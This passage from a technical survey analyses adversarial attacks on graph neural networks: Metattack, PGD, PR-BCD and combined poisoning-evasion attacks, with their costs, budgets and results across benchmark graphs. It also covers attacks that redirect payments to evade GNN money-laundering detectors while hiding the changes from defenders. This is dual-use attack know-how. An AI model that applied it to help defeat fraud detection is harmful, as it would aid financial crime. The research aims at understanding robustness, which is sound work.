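Metattack uses nearly the same linear surrogate as Nettack. It scores each pair of nodes as an ordinary gradient attack would, but with the meta-gradient in place of the gradient:

S(u,v) = (1 − 2·A[u,v]) · dL_attack/dA[u,v]

The attack then runs as follows:

1. Train the surrogate on the clean graph and predict the labels of the unlabelled nodes.
2. Start again from random weights and train for 100 steps on the current graph.
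3. Work backwards through those steps to get the meta-gradient for every pair of nodes.
4. Flip the permitted pair with the highest score.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

For 399 flips, this takes 399 short training runs, instead of one for every candidate flip.

Flipping whole edges keeps the graph realistic, whereas ordinary gradient steps would fill the adjacency matrix A with millions of fractional edges. The limits on flips are the same as for Dice, and Zügner and Günnemann found that one of them, the degree test, did little to reduce the damage.

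### Which loss should the attacker raise?

The attacker can't calculate the loss on the unlabelled nodes without knowing their true classes. Meta-Train, one of two substitutes that Zügner and Günnemann tried, raises the loss on the labelled nodes instead, on the reasoning that a model that can't fit its training data will probably do badly elsewhere too. But a model can fit its training data well and still generalise poorly, so a low training loss doesn't mean that the attack has failed.

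Meta-Self instead uses the labels predicted in step 1 and raises the loss on the unlabelled nodes. It still trains the surrogate only on the real labels and uses the predicted ones only to measure the damage. At r = 5%, Meta-Self raised a GCN's misclassification rate on Cora-ML from 16.6% to 24.5%, and Meta-Train raised it to 22.0%.

Knowing the true labels hardly helps the attacker. Zügner and Günnemann also ran Metattack with the true labels of all the test nodes, which no real attacker would have. At the same budget, the GCN's misclassification rate was lower than with guessed labels on Cora-ML, at 21.0%, and slightly lower on Citeseer (34.2% against 34.6%). It was clearly higher only on PolBlogs (25.6% against 22.5%).

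### Cheaper versions

The simplest way to save computation is to drop the second term of the meta-gradient and differentiate only through the final, fixed weights. This first-order version barely works. At r = 5%, the GCN misclassified 17.2% of nodes on Cora-ML and 28.3% on Citeseer, compared with 16.6% and 28.5% on the clean graphs. Nearly all of Metattack's strength against the GCN therefore comes from accounting for how the flips will change the weights.

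A better approximation adds up ordinary gradients from the whole of training:

Σ [ λ · ∂L_train(θ_t; A)/∂A + (1 − λ) · ∂L_self(θ_t; A)/∂A ], summed over the steps t

L_self is the loss on the predicted labels, and λ sets the balance between the two losses. In each term, the attack treats the weights at that step as constants, so it needs no second derivatives and doesn't have to store the earlier weights. With λ = 1, the GCN misclassified 21.8% of nodes on Cora-ML and 31.9% on Citeseer, compared with 22.0% and 30.3% under the full Meta-Train attack. To explain why this works, Zügner and Günnemann offer only the intuition that the sum points in the direction that raised the loss most on average over training.

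Simulating fewer training steps can strengthen or weaken the attack. When Meta-Self simulated 10 steps instead of 100, the misclassification rate rose to 29.7% on Cora-ML but fell from 22.5% to 17.4% on PolBlogs. Mujkanovic and colleagues report that simulating training with Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, can also weaken Metattack, and that switching to plain gradient descent can strengthen it.

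None of these shortcuts removes the main obstacle, memory. The full attack needs space proportional to N² + T·|θ|, where |θ| is the number of weights. On PubMed, N² is about 389 million, while 100 copies of the surrogate's weights come to only 150,000 numbers. The approximation avoids storing those copies but still has to hold a gradient for every pair of nodes. Zügner and Günnemann used it to attack PubMed with 30 training steps, and suggested that a future version could filter out unpromising pairs first.

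### Bad weights or misleading edges?

Zügner and Günnemann trained one model on the clean Cora-ML graph and another on a version in which Metattack had changed 25% of the edges. They then tested each set of weights on both graphs to separate the two ways an altered graph can do harm.

| Graph used for prediction | Weights from the clean graph | Weights from the poisoned graph |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85% correct | 52% correct |
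| Poisoned | 83% correct | 49% correct |

The attack works almost entirely by corrupting what the model learns in training. Training on the poisoned graph lowers accuracy by 33 or 34 percentage points, even when the model then makes its predictions on the clean graph. If the model is trained on the clean graph and only makes predictions on the poisoned one, accuracy falls by two or three points. An owner who trained on the poisoned graph therefore could not repair the model just by restoring the edges, and would have to retrain it.

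This fits the experiment in *Black-box Gradient Attack*, where Metattack's edge flips clustered around the training nodes and lost most of their effect when the victim model trained on other nodes.

The direct effect is sometimes larger. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, tested Metattack on Cora with only 140 labelled nodes and r = 5%. Its flips raised the misclassification rate of a model with fixed weights from 18.2% to 22.7%, and that of a retrained model to 29.6%. Some of the second increase may be due to the retraining itself, which they warn could have produced poor weights. The swap involved edges that Metattack chose for their effect on training, and flips chosen to mislead an already trained model do much more direct damage.

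### Seeing 30% of the nodes

Metattack normally uses the whole graph. In one test on Cora-ML and Citeseer, Zügner and Günnemann gave it only the labelled 10% of nodes and randomly chosen neighbours, up to 30% of all nodes. They ran the attack on this subgraph with a 10% budget, copied the edge flips into the full graph and trained the victim models on it.

An attacker who saw only part of the graph raised the GCN's misclassification rate on Cora-ML from 16.6% to 21.2%. With the full graph and the same budget, the rate reached 34.5%, so the partial view gave about a quarter of the effect. On Citeseer, the GCN's rate rose only from 28.5% to 28.7%, which is within the margin of error. However, an approximation that needs less computation raised it to 30.9%, and the full attack raised a Column Network's rate from 28.3% to 31.4%.

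In this setting, which Zügner and Günnemann call highly restricted, the attacker still sees every labelled node, and those nodes matter most for corrupting the weights. An attacker who saw a random 30% of the graph would know only about 30% of the labels and would probably do worse.

### Flip probabilities instead of single flips

Metattack is greedy, so it never undoes a flip, even if later flips make it useless. Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that greedy attacks have a practical advantage, because one run with a large budget also gives the attack for every smaller budget. But they tend to be weaker.

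Xu and colleagues adjust all the flips together. Every pair of nodes gets a variable s between 0 and 1, the probability of flipping it. As in Blackknife, which later used the same formula, raising s weakens an existing edge and strengthens a missing one. The attack, known as projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats two steps, in these experiments 200 times:

1. Change every s in the direction that raises the victim's loss.
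2. Move the values back within the budget, so that each lies between 0 and 1 and their sum is at most Δ.

The second step, projection, clips the values to the range from 0 to 1. If their total is then over the budget Δ, the attack subtracts the same number μ from each of the unclipped values and clips again, choosing μ so that the total is exactly Δ. Suppose four pairs have the values 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and −0.1 and the budget is one flip. Subtracting μ = 0.3 gives 0.6, 0.4, −0.1 and −0.4, and clipping the negative values to zero leaves a total of 1. A pair that drops to zero can return in a later round if its gradient improves. The attack finds μ by bisection, repeatedly halving the range that contains it.

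The result is a table of probabilities rather than a graph, so Xu and colleagues draw 20 random graphs from it, discard any that exceed the budget and keep the most damaging one. This conversion can weaken the attack, because an edge of strength 0.4 doesn't affect a GCN in the same way as a 40% chance of a whole edge.

On a GCN with fixed weights and r = 5%, PGD raised the misclassification rate from 18.2% to 28.0% on Cora and from 28.9% to 36.0% on Citeseer. A greedy attack on the same model reached 25.2% and 34.6%. PGD's ability to revise earlier choices therefore added 2.8 percentage points on Cora and 1.4 on Citeseer.

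These are white-box evasion attacks. For poisoning, Xu and colleagues alternate between updating the weights on the current altered graph and updating the flip probabilities. Each probability update treats the weights as fixed, so the method only approximates the two-level problem, leaving out the same term as the first-order version of Metattack. According to Mujkanovic and colleagues, the alternating attack is even weaker than computing flips against a trained model and reusing them to poison the training graph.

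They recommend unrolling the training instead, which almost always works better than reusing evasion flips. Their own attack, Meta-PGD, uses Metattack's meta-gradients in PGD's updates and often does more damage than the greedy version. It is harder to use because the search can stall and sometimes has to start from flips that another attack found.

### Scaling to millions of nodes

PGD also stores a value for every pair of nodes. SGA avoids this by looking only at the part of the graph around its target, but a global attack has no single target. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) gives adjacency matrix sizes that show how quickly storing every pair becomes impossible as graphs grow.

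| Graph | Nodes | Storing every pair | Storing existing edges only |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 19,700 | 1.56 GB | 1.8 MB |
| arXiv | 169,300 | 115 GB | 23 MB |
| Products | 2.4 million | 24 TB | 2.5 GB |
| Papers100M | 111 million | 49 PB | 32 GB |

An attack needs several times as much memory as the matrix itself, so attacking PubMed takes about 20 GB. Geisler and colleagues estimate that earlier methods would need roughly an exabyte, or a billion gigabytes, for Papers100M.

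Their attack, projected randomised block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), relies on the fact that the final answer contains at most Δ flips, so nearly all the values in PGD's huge table end up as zero. It works on a block of b pairs at a time:

1. Draw b random pairs and set their flip probabilities to zero.
2. Take a gradient step on these pairs alone and project the result onto the budget.
3. Keep the pairs with positive probabilities and replace the others with new random pairs. If more than half of the pairs are positive, replace the weakest half of the block.
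4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds, then stop replacing pairs and fine-tune the ones that remain.
5. Draw whole flips from the probabilities, as in PGD.

The extra memory grows with the block size b, not with N². Most pairs never enter the block. On arXiv, a block of one million pairs would cover at most 0.7% of all pairs in 100 rounds. Searching so few pairs works if many different flips do about equal harm, because the attacker then needs only some good flips, not the best ones. On Cora-ML at r = 10%, PGD lowered a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 66.2%, and PR-BCD lowered it to 64.5%, so saving memory did not weaken the attack in this test. Block size matters more on larger graphs, but running more rounds can make up for a small block.

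Geisler and colleagues ran global attacks on graphs of up to about 2.4 million nodes. On the Products graph, changing roughly 2% of the edges lowered accuracy to below 60%, about the level of a network that ignores the edges. On the arXiv graph, training the GNN and attacking it took less than two minutes in total.

The reported figure of 111 million nodes is for attacks on single nodes. These attacks used PPRGo, a GNN that gathers features in one step from a few important nodes, which it finds with a version of Google's PageRank. The GNN's own memory use was often the bottleneck, since training a three-layer GCN on Products already takes about 30 GB.

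### A loss that doesn't waste the budget

On large graphs, Geisler and colleagues often saw the cross-entropy loss rise while accuracy stayed the same, because the attack was using its edge flips on nodes that the model already misclassified.

Take a node in a two-class graph to which the model gives a 10% probability of its true class. Pushing this down to 1% raises the cross-entropy by 2.3 but adds no error. Pushing another node from 55% to 45% does add an error, yet raises the loss by only 0.2. Geisler and colleagues replace cross-entropy with

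tanh( max z_c − z_{c*} ), over all classes c other than the true class c*

where z stands for the scores before softmax. Tanh levels off for large values, so the first change now adds only 0.02 and the second adds 0.40.

A simpler remedy is to leave misclassified nodes out of the loss. In a greedy attack on PubMed, this lowered accuracy by twice as much as ordinary cross-entropy did. It hardly helped PGD, probably because once a node drops out of the loss, the next projection removes its edge flips, so the node is classified correctly again and has to be attacked again. The tanh loss avoids this by favoring perturbations that push a node some distance past the decision boundary.

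The same waste may explain why true labels helped Metattack so little. With true labels, the loss includes nodes that the surrogate already misclassifies, and cross-entropy draws flips towards them. Predicted labels avoid this at the start of the attack because they match the surrogate's own predictions for every unlabelled node.

PR-BCD needs the victim's gradients, so an attacker without access to them has to run it on a surrogate. In the Cora-ML test at r = 10%, flips computed on the GCN also lowered PPRGo's accuracy from 82.6% to 70.0%, a smaller drop than the GCN's. The 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues includes PGD and PR-BCD only as attacks on single nodes, so it doesn't retest the global results.

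### Attacking before and after training

Someone who can edit a public graph before training can often edit it again afterwards. *Poisoning × Evasion* (Erdogan, Geisler and Günnemann, 2023) combines both kinds of edit in a "symbiotic" attack. The attack splits its budget equally between poisoning before training and evasion afterwards, using PR-BCD for both. The attacker knows the victim's architecture but not its trained weights.

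In the sequential version, the attacker poisons the graph, lets the model train and then launches the evasion attack. In the joint version, each round of the poisoning attack simulates the later evasion attack and measures the loss on the resulting graph. The attacker can then choose poisoning changes that make the evasion attack more effective.

The table gives a GCN's accuracy at r = 5%. For the combined attack, it shows whichever version did more damage.

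| Graph | Clean | Evasion | Poisoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 78% | 41% | 46% | 35% |
| Citeseer | 68% | 41% | 40% | 38% |
| PubMed | 78% | 41% | 12% | 3% |

*Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) describes poisoning as more damaging than evasion, but in these results that is clearly true only on PubMed. PubMed has three classes, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time. The poisoned model's accuracy of 12% means that it has learned to be systematically wrong, like the model with the negative weight.

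The number of labelled nodes probably explains the difference. Erdogan and colleagues used 20 per class, which makes 60 on PubMed. A 5% budget on PubMed is about 2,200 flips, or 37 per labelled node, compared with about two per labelled node on Cora and Citeseer. The same percentage budget therefore gives the attacker enough flips on PubMed to overwhelm the few nodes the model learns from.

The test also favoured the attacker by measuring accuracy on only 10% of the nodes. On PubMed, this gave the attacker more than one edge flip for each of the 1,972 test nodes. Accuracy after evasion attacks rose considerably as the test set grew. Poisoning on PubMed lost much less of its effect, because it damages the model's weights, which harms predictions for all the nodes.

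Combining poisoning and evasion isn't always the best use of the budget. Against a GAT on Cora, evasion alone lowered accuracy to 22%, while the combined attack lowered it only to 29%. In the inductive setting, where the test nodes join the graph after training, poisoning alone lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora only from 75% to 68%. But the combined attack lowered it to 30%, compared with 42% when the whole budget went to evasion, so the poisoning seems to have made the model easier to mislead later.

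## How does the damage grow with the share of edges perturbed?

A perturbation rate of 5%, a common choice in studies of global attacks, can mean very different amounts of tampering on different graphs.

### What 5% amounts to

On Cora-ML, perturbing 5% of the edges means 399 flips, or 0.01% of all possible flips. But each flip changes the neighbourhoods of two nodes, so the 399 flips make 798 neighbourhood changes, an average of 0.28 per node across the 2,810 nodes. This average equals the share of edges perturbed, r, times the average number of neighbours, so for a given r it is higher on denser graphs.

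| Graph | Flips at 5% | Share of all node pairs | Changed edge ends per node | Flips per labelled node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 399 | 0.010% | 0.28 | 1.4 |
| Citeseer | 188 | 0.008% | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| PolBlogs | 836 | 0.112% | 1.37 | 6.8 |
| PubMed | 2,216 | 0.001% | 0.22 | 1.1 |

The last column assumes that 10% of the nodes have labels. PolBlogs has fewer than half as many nodes as Cora-ML, yet the same perturbation rate allows more than twice as many flips.

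Perturbing 5% of the edges changes an average of 1.37 edge ends per node on PolBlogs and 0.28 on Cora-ML. An attacker who spread the flips evenly would gain little from the larger number, because the average neighbourhood is also larger on PolBlogs (27 links, compared with 5.7 on Cora-ML), and the same 5% of it changes. But an attacker can concentrate the flips on blogs with few links.

In a poisoning attack, the damage also depends on the number of labelled nodes, which is not determined by the number of edges. If PolBlogs had only 20 labelled blogs per class, 836 edge flips would amount to about 21 per labelled blog.

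### Results at 1%, 5% and 10%

Zügner and Günnemann ran their 2019 poisoning attacks at three perturbation rates, with 10% of the nodes labelled. The table shows the percentage of unlabelled nodes that a GCN misclassified after training on the altered graph. Meta-Self is the version of Metattack that uses predicted labels for the unlabelled nodes, while Dice used the true labels of all nodes.

| Graph | Attack | Clean | 1% | 5% | 10% |
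|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | Dice | 16.6 | 16.6 | 18.0 | 19.5 |
| Cora-ML | Meta-Self | 16.6 | 17.0 | 24.5 | 34.5 |
| Citeseer | Dice | 28.5 | 28.4 | 28.9 | 29.7 |
| Citeseer | Meta-Self | 28.5 | 29.2 | 34.6 | 38.6 |
| PolBlogs | Dice | 6.4 | 7.7 | 11.2 | 14.4 |
| PolBlogs | Meta-Self | 6.4 | 11.4 | 22.5 | 26.1 |

The PubMed experiments tested only one perturbation level, 5% of edges, and used a less computationally demanding approximation of Metattack. Dice raised the GCN's misclassification rate from 13.8% to 15.3%, and the approximation raised it to 16.4%.

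With 1% of edges perturbed, most of the differences on the two citation graphs are within the noise. On Cora-ML, the 95% confidence interval for the GCN's misclassification rate is 16.3% to 16.9% on the clean graph and 16.6% to 17.4% under Meta-Self. The midpoints differ by 0.4 points, or about 10 of the 2,529 papers. Under Meta-Train, the version of Metattack that raises the loss on the labelled nodes, the rate was 16.2%, slightly lower than on the clean graph.

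PolBlogs is the exception, since Meta-Self clearly did damage there at 1%. This may be because the attacker has more flips per labelled node on PolBlogs, with 167 flips for 122 labelled nodes, compared with 80 for 281 on Cora-ML and 38 for 211 on Citeseer.

The share of edges perturbed can also change which attack looks best. On Cora-ML, Meta-Self did more damage than Meta-Train with 5% of edges perturbed (24.5% against 22.0%) but less with 10% (34.5% against 37.3%). The same reversal happened on PolBlogs.

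### The shape of the curve

Dice's damage grows roughly in proportion to its budget. On Cora-ML, the damage was 1.4 percentage points with 5% of edges perturbed and 2.9 with 10%. This is expected of random flips, because each does about as much harm as the one before, and the homophily Dice removes is also proportional to the budget.

Meta-Self's curve varies more. On Cora-ML, the second 5% of the edges added 10.0 points, more than the 7.9 from the first 5%. The second 5% added less than the first on Citeseer (4.0 points compared with 6.1) and PolBlogs (3.6 compared with 16.1). Growth on Cora-ML must eventually slow too. In the experiment that swapped weights between graphs, Metattack changed 25% of the edges and the GCN misclassified 51% of nodes, so the last 15% of the edges added about as much as the first 10%.

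The table shows how many additional nodes the GCN misclassified per 100 flips, calculated from the misclassification rates above. By this measure, a different graph appears most vulnerable.

| Graph | Dice, 5% | Dice, 10% | Meta-Self, 5% | Meta-Self, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 9 | 9 | 50 | 57 |
| Citeseer | 4 | 6 | 62 | 51 |
| PolBlogs | 6 | 5 | 21 | 13 |

At the same perturbation rate, the attacks damaged PolBlogs far more than the other graphs, because the attacker had more flips and fewer nodes to spread them over. At 5%, Dice added 4.8 points on PolBlogs and 1.4 on Cora-ML. Per flip, both attacks did less damage on PolBlogs than on Cora-ML.

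Some curves have a jump. DeepWalk, which learns from random walks and ignores features, misclassified 5.3% of the nodes on the clean PolBlogs graph and 6.6% after Meta-Self changed 1% of the edges. The error rate rose to 59.0% with 5% of the edges changed and 60.7% with 10%. With Meta-Train the jump came later, from 14.5% at 5% to 73.7% at 10%. PolBlogs has only two classes, so an error rate well above 50% means the model has learned the classes backwards. A test at a single rate could fall on either side of such a jump and give a misleading idea of how robust the model is.

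### When the edges do more harm than good

A GCN is worth using only if the edges improve its predictions. Zügner and Günnemann compared a GCN on Citeseer with logistic regression, a simple classifier that used only each paper's words. The GCN did better on the clean graph, but after Meta-Self changed 5% of the edges, both the GCN and the Column Network did worse than logistic regression.

This threshold came early on Citeseer because the edges added little accuracy there. The GCN's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 65.4%, so the simple classifier's accuracy must lie between the two, and the clean edges added at most 6.1 points. Where edges contribute more, an attacker has to do more damage to cancel the benefit. In *Deeper Insights*, for example, edges added 24 points on a citation graph with few labels. Dice lowered accuracy on Cora-ML by about 0.3 points for each 1% of the edges perturbed. At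 that rate, cancelling 24 points would take perturbing roughly 80% of the edges.

The threshold also limits how much an attacker can gain against an owner who notices the problem, since the owner can discard the edges and classify by features alone. This fallback is not available for PolBlogs, because its nodes have no features.

### Dice at 40%, with features from language models

Most features in these experiments simply recorded which words a paper contains. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) replaced them with features from language models, which capture more of a text's meaning. It combined eight ways of producing such features with three types of GNN, and compared the resulting 24 models with GNNs that used traditional features.

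The tests used Metattack at 5% and 20% of edges, and Dice at higher rates of 10% and 40% because it usually does little damage. The detailed Dice results are for 40%, which is about 2,170 edge flips on Cora. At that rate, a graph that started with a homophily of 0.80 would still have 0.60, so most edges would still join nodes of the same class.

The table shows accuracy before and after Dice. TAPE, one of the eight methods, prompts GPT-3.5 to predict and explain each node's class, then uses a smaller language model to turn the original text and the explanation into features. The products graph links items that customers buy together, and the 2023 papers graph contains computer science papers from 2023 or later.

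| Graph | Features | GCN | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Traditional | 81.0% → 68.6% | 80.0% → 67.9% |
| Cora | TAPE | 81.7% → 70.8% | 81.8% → 71.8% |
| PubMed | Traditional | 86.2% → 74.4% | 85.4% → 82.8% |
| PubMed | TAPE | 93.1% → 85.7% | 94.5% → 94.3% |
| Products | Traditional | 66.0% → 55.4% | 62.3% → 50.9% |
| Products | TAPE | 85.9% → 81.0% | 86.1% → 85.1% |
| 2023 papers | Traditional | 57.7% → 50.1% | 56.3% → 54.0% |
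| 2023 papers | TAPE | 74.5% → 67.1% | 74.3% → 73.2% |

With traditional features, Dice's damage still seems proportional to its budget at 40%. Scaling up the 2019 result for Cora-ML at 10% predicts a loss of 11.6 points at 40%, and the GCN on Cora lost 12.4. On PubMed, scaling up the 5% result predicts a loss of 12.0 points, and the actual loss was 11.9. The close agreement is partly luck, because Cora and Cora-ML are different graphs and the two studies trained their models differently.

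Models with language-model features were more accurate after the attack on all four graphs, but often because they had started with higher accuracy. On the 2023 papers, the GCN lost 7.3 points with TAPE and 7.6 without it. The benefit was clearer on PubMed and the products graph, especially with GraphSAGE. TAPE's features include a prediction of the node's class, and GraphSAGE keeps a node's own features separate from its neighbours', so it relies little on the edges. Another method, based on the language model ModernBERT, did not protect the GCN on Cora, and accuracy fell from 77.7% to 65.3%.

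The language models may have seen some of the older datasets, including the answers, during their own training. To test whether this explained the results, the researchers trained one of the models on data that included test-set examples, varying their share from 0% to 100%. More leakage raised accuracy, but the proportion of accuracy lost under attack hardly changed.

*Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* uses the label "high perturbation level" for both Dice at 40% of edges and Metattack at 20%. At these levels, the GCN with traditional features had an accuracy of 68.6% on Cora under Dice and 74.6% under Metattack. This doesn't show that Dice is the stronger attack, because it perturbed twice the share of edges.

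Papers in this field have long tested different attacks at different budgets. In *Uncertainty-Matching Graph Neural Networks to Defend Against Poisoning Attacks*, Shanthamallu, Thiagarajan and Spanias (2020) tested Dice at 10% to 100% of the edges but Metattack at 1% to 10%. They chose lower rates for Metattack because its surrogate closely resembles the models under attack, which makes it very powerful. Using different ranges is a reasonable way to get visible effects from both attacks, but not a reasonable way to compare them.

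The same attack at the same rate can give very different results. Metattack at 20% left a GCN with 74.6% accuracy on Cora in the 2026 tests, but 55.9% in *Black-box Gradient Attack*. Both used 10% of the nodes for training and another 10% for validation. They may have used different versions of Metattack, or one may have trained its victim models on different nodes from those the attack had aimed at, which greatly weakens the attack.

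### A budget for the graph or for each node

Targeted attacks usually have a budget for each target. Nettack's original 2018 budget was the target's degree plus 2, and with that budget it succeeded against targets of nearly every degree.

| Target's neighbours | Correct before the attack | Correct after Nettack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 87.8% | 0.3% |
| 6 to 10 | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| 11 to 20 | 100% | 1.4% |
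| 21 to 100 | 100% | 3.6% |
| 100 or more | 100% | 5.0% |

Ngo and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in their 2026 benchmark, which allowed one to five flips per target. On homophilous graphs, undefended models misclassified only 5% to 28% of the high-degree targets after poisoning.

Both results follow from the way a GCN averages. In the one-layer example, a class A node with 30 class A neighbours has a sum of 31. Adding five class B neighbours lowers the sum to 26 and the mean to 26/36, or 0.72, which is still far from zero. Nettack's original budget would allow 32 edge changes, exactly the number needed to flip the prediction. High-degree nodes are therefore hard to attack with a fixed number of edge changes, but not with a budget that grows with their degree.

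The targeted tests in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* support this. They used only targets with more than ten neighbours and allowed Nettack up to five changes per target. With traditional features, the GCN's accuracy on these targets fell from 85.5% to 58.2% on Cora, from 89.5% to 70.9% on PubMed, and from 84.7% to 75.1% on the products graph. These drops are serious but far smaller than those in 2018.

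With a fixed budget per target, the first flip does the most damage. On homophilous graphs, Ngo and colleagues found an average misclassification rate of 27.8% after one flip and 52.2% after five, across seven attacks and four undefended models, so the four extra flips together added less than the first. On a citation graph with 169,343 papers, the rates for SGA against a GCN were 37%, 49%, 56%, 57% and 59% as the budget rose from one flip to five.

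This levelling off probably comes from the mix of targets. Nodes with small margins are misclassified after one or two flips, while well-connected nodes need many more. Ten of the 50 targets in each run were the correctly classified nodes with the highest degrees.

Ngo and colleagues argue that earlier evaluations exaggerated the threat by neglecting high-degree nodes, since average degrees in real networks are much higher than in Cora. This is a fair criticism of the usual choice of targets, but average degree is a poor guide to the accounts most likely to be involved in an attack. A fraudster's new account may have only a few links even in a dense network, and low-degree nodes were among the easiest to attack in the same benchmark.

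A budget that grows with degree can also become very large. For a Cora-ML paper with 100 neighbours, it allows 102 edge changes to alter a single prediction, about 1.3% of all the edges in the graph. A global attacker at r = 5% has 399 changes, about four times as many, for all 2,529 unlabelled papers. By the n + 2 rule, altering the prediction for a paper with the average of 5.7 neighbours takes about 7.7 changes, so 399 would be enough for about 52 papers, or perhaps twice as many if every change harmed the papers at both ends of the edge. Meta-Self caused about 200 extra errors with the same budget, partly because some papers have small margins, but mostly because it corrupts the weights that all papers share.

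### Does a small budget leave the right answer unchanged?

Gosch and colleagues, who showed that an attack can change a node's correct class, also measure how much of a model's apparent robustness consists of ignoring such changes. They call this over-robustness:

over-robustness = 1 − R(f,g) / R(f)

R(f) is the robustness of a model f as usually measured. R(f,g) includes only its robustness to changes that leave the true class intact, according to a reference classifier g. For the synthetic graphs, g is the best possible classifier. If R(f,g) is four fifths of R(f), the model's over-robustness is 0.2.

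If the flips are spread out, a global budget of 5% changes few neighbourhoods enough to alter a node's most probable class. If 798 changed edge ends fell at random on the nodes of Cora-ML, about 75% of the nodes would receive none, 21% one and 3% more than one. In the synthetic graphs, a single new edge altered the most probable class of 2% or 9% of targets, depending on how informative the features were. If the same rates held on Cora-ML, the most probable class would change for roughly 0.4% to 2% of the nodes.

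Dice did about that much damage at this rate, 1.4 points. The estimate is crude because it applies results from a synthetic graph to a real one and treats deletions like insertions. Still, some of Dice's small effect may be a loss that no classifier could avoid.

The same explanation doesn't hold for Metattack. In the weight-swapping experiment, a GCN trained on the clean graph lost only about two points of accuracy on the altered one. The altered graph therefore still contained nearly all the information the model needed, but the poisoned model had not learned to use it.

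### Would anyone notice?

At r = 5%, Dice changes Cora's clustering coefficient only slightly, and an attacker who chooses edges carefully can avoid a statistically significant change in any statistic that Jo and colleagues tested.

Another possible warning sign is a drop in neighbour consistency, the average similarity between the features of connected nodes. On a scale where identical features score 100, Metattack with 20% of edges perturbed lowered it from 39.9 to 36.0 on PubMed with traditional features. That drop is modest for an attack that changed nearly 9,000 edges, and a defender who had never seen the clean graph would not know that 39.9 was normal, though *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* treats the drop as a detectable anomaly.

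Attackers can also learn to preserve whatever a defender monitors. Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, studied payment networks in which two accounts can share many separate transactions. Their attack redirects a payment to a different recipient. A defender might watch for changes in the number of short cycles, in which money returns to its starting account after two or three payments, so the attack's objective includes a penalty for such changes.

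Heijmans and colleagues tested the attack on synthetic networks of 8,192 accounts and about 49,000 payments, redirecting up to 10% of the payments. The model had to recognise 11 patterns, such as cycles and accounts that receive many payments. Its score was the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high if the model finds most of the true cases with few false alarms. The attack lowered this score from 99% to 79.5%. With a small penalty added, the attack changed the cycle counts much less and still lowered the score to 80.4%. The researchers acknowledge that a defender could still track other statistics.

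Some of the 20-point drop may reflect patterns that no longer exist, because the attack's objective uses the labels of the clean network. For example, if a redirected payment breaks the only cycle through an account, a model that stops reporting a cycle there is correct about the altered network but is scored as wrong.

### What can a real attacker afford to change?

Measuring an attack by the percentage of all edges changed assumes that the attacker can change any edge and that every change is equally hard to make. Heijmans and colleagues dropped the first assumption in a second set of tests, on simulated bank transactions, where the model labels each transaction as legal or illicit. Money launderers can redirect only their own illicit transactions, and only to other criminal accounts. The sender, amount and time stay the same. A redirected transaction still moves money between criminals,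 so its illicit label remains correct.

The budget in these tests is a share of the illicit transactions. One of the two datasets has about 860,000 transactions in its test period, of which 1,611 are illicit. Redirecting half of the illicit ones changes about 806 transactions, or 0.09% of the period's total. This attack is tiny by the usual measure, the share of all edges perturbed, but it requires the launderers to redirect half of their transactions.

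The damage was limited. Redirecting up to 5% of the illicit transactions lowered the detection score by less than 5% of its original value on both datasets, and redirecting half lowered it by up to a fifth. Random redirections under the same rules did much less damage. The damage also depended on the detector. Redirecting half of the illicit transactions lowered the score of a second type of GNN by about 3% on one dataset and 24% on the other.

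For comparison, Heijmans and colleagues let the attacker redirect any transaction to any account. Redirecting 10% of all transactions lowered the score by 39% to 70% across four datasets. Random redirections alone lowered it by 19% to 64%, so the number of changes accounts for much of this damage. On the dataset with 1,611 illicit transactions, 10% of the transactions in the test period is about 86,000 changes, more than 100 times as many as when the launderers redirected half of their own transactions.

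Even the restricted attack gives the attacker other advantages. The attacker knows the detector's weights and the whole transaction network, and can use all 6,357 criminal accounts in the dataset. In reality, separate gangs may not cooperate, and a recipient may keep the money or charge for passing it on. The study limits which transactions the attacker can redirect, but treats redirecting them as free.

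The difficulty of changing an edge also matters in citation graphs. At r = 5% on Cora-ML, an attacker using Dice would have to delete about 200 citations, most of them from papers that other people have already published. Adding 200 citations would be easier, but only for someone who could write or revise papers in several fields. A budget of 399 flips counts deletions and additions equally, regardless of difficulty.

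## Why does Dice do less damage than surrogate attacks on the same budget?

At r = 5% on Cora-ML, Dice raised a GCN's misclassification rate by 1.4 percentage points, while Meta-Self raised it by 7.9. Dice did less damage even though it uses the true class of every node, whereas Meta-Self predicts most of them.

### The kind of edge

Zügner and Günnemann sorted Meta-Self's edge flips on Cora-ML by whether the two nodes shared a class, and most were the same kinds of change that Dice makes.

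| | Same class | Different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Insertions | 9.4% | 71.4% |
| Deletions | 15.3% | 3.9% |

About 87% of Meta-Self's flips follow Dice's rule. The clearest difference is that four fifths of Meta-Self's flips are insertions, compared with about half of Dice's. Insertions lower homophily faster than deletions do, but the flips that break the rule cancel most of that advantage. In a graph with h = 0.80, Meta-Self's mix would lower homophily to 0.773 at r = 5%, and Dice would lower it to 0.775. The two attacks therefore have almost the same effect on homophily, although Meta-Self does more than five times as much damage.

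Dice would still do less damage than surrogate attacks if it only inserted edges. Homophily would fall to 0.762, a drop about one and a half times as large as usual. If the damage grew in proportion, Dice would do roughly 2.1 points of damage instead of 1.4.

### Degree and distance

Zügner and Günnemann also tested whether the edges that Meta-Self inserted had distinctive properties. They examined the shortest path between the two nodes before the insertion, the betweenness of the new edge and the degrees of the nodes it joined. None of these clearly distinguished the inserted edges from ordinary ones. Meta-Self had only a slight tendency to join low-degree nodes that were further apart than average, and it remained unclear why its edge flips were so harmful.

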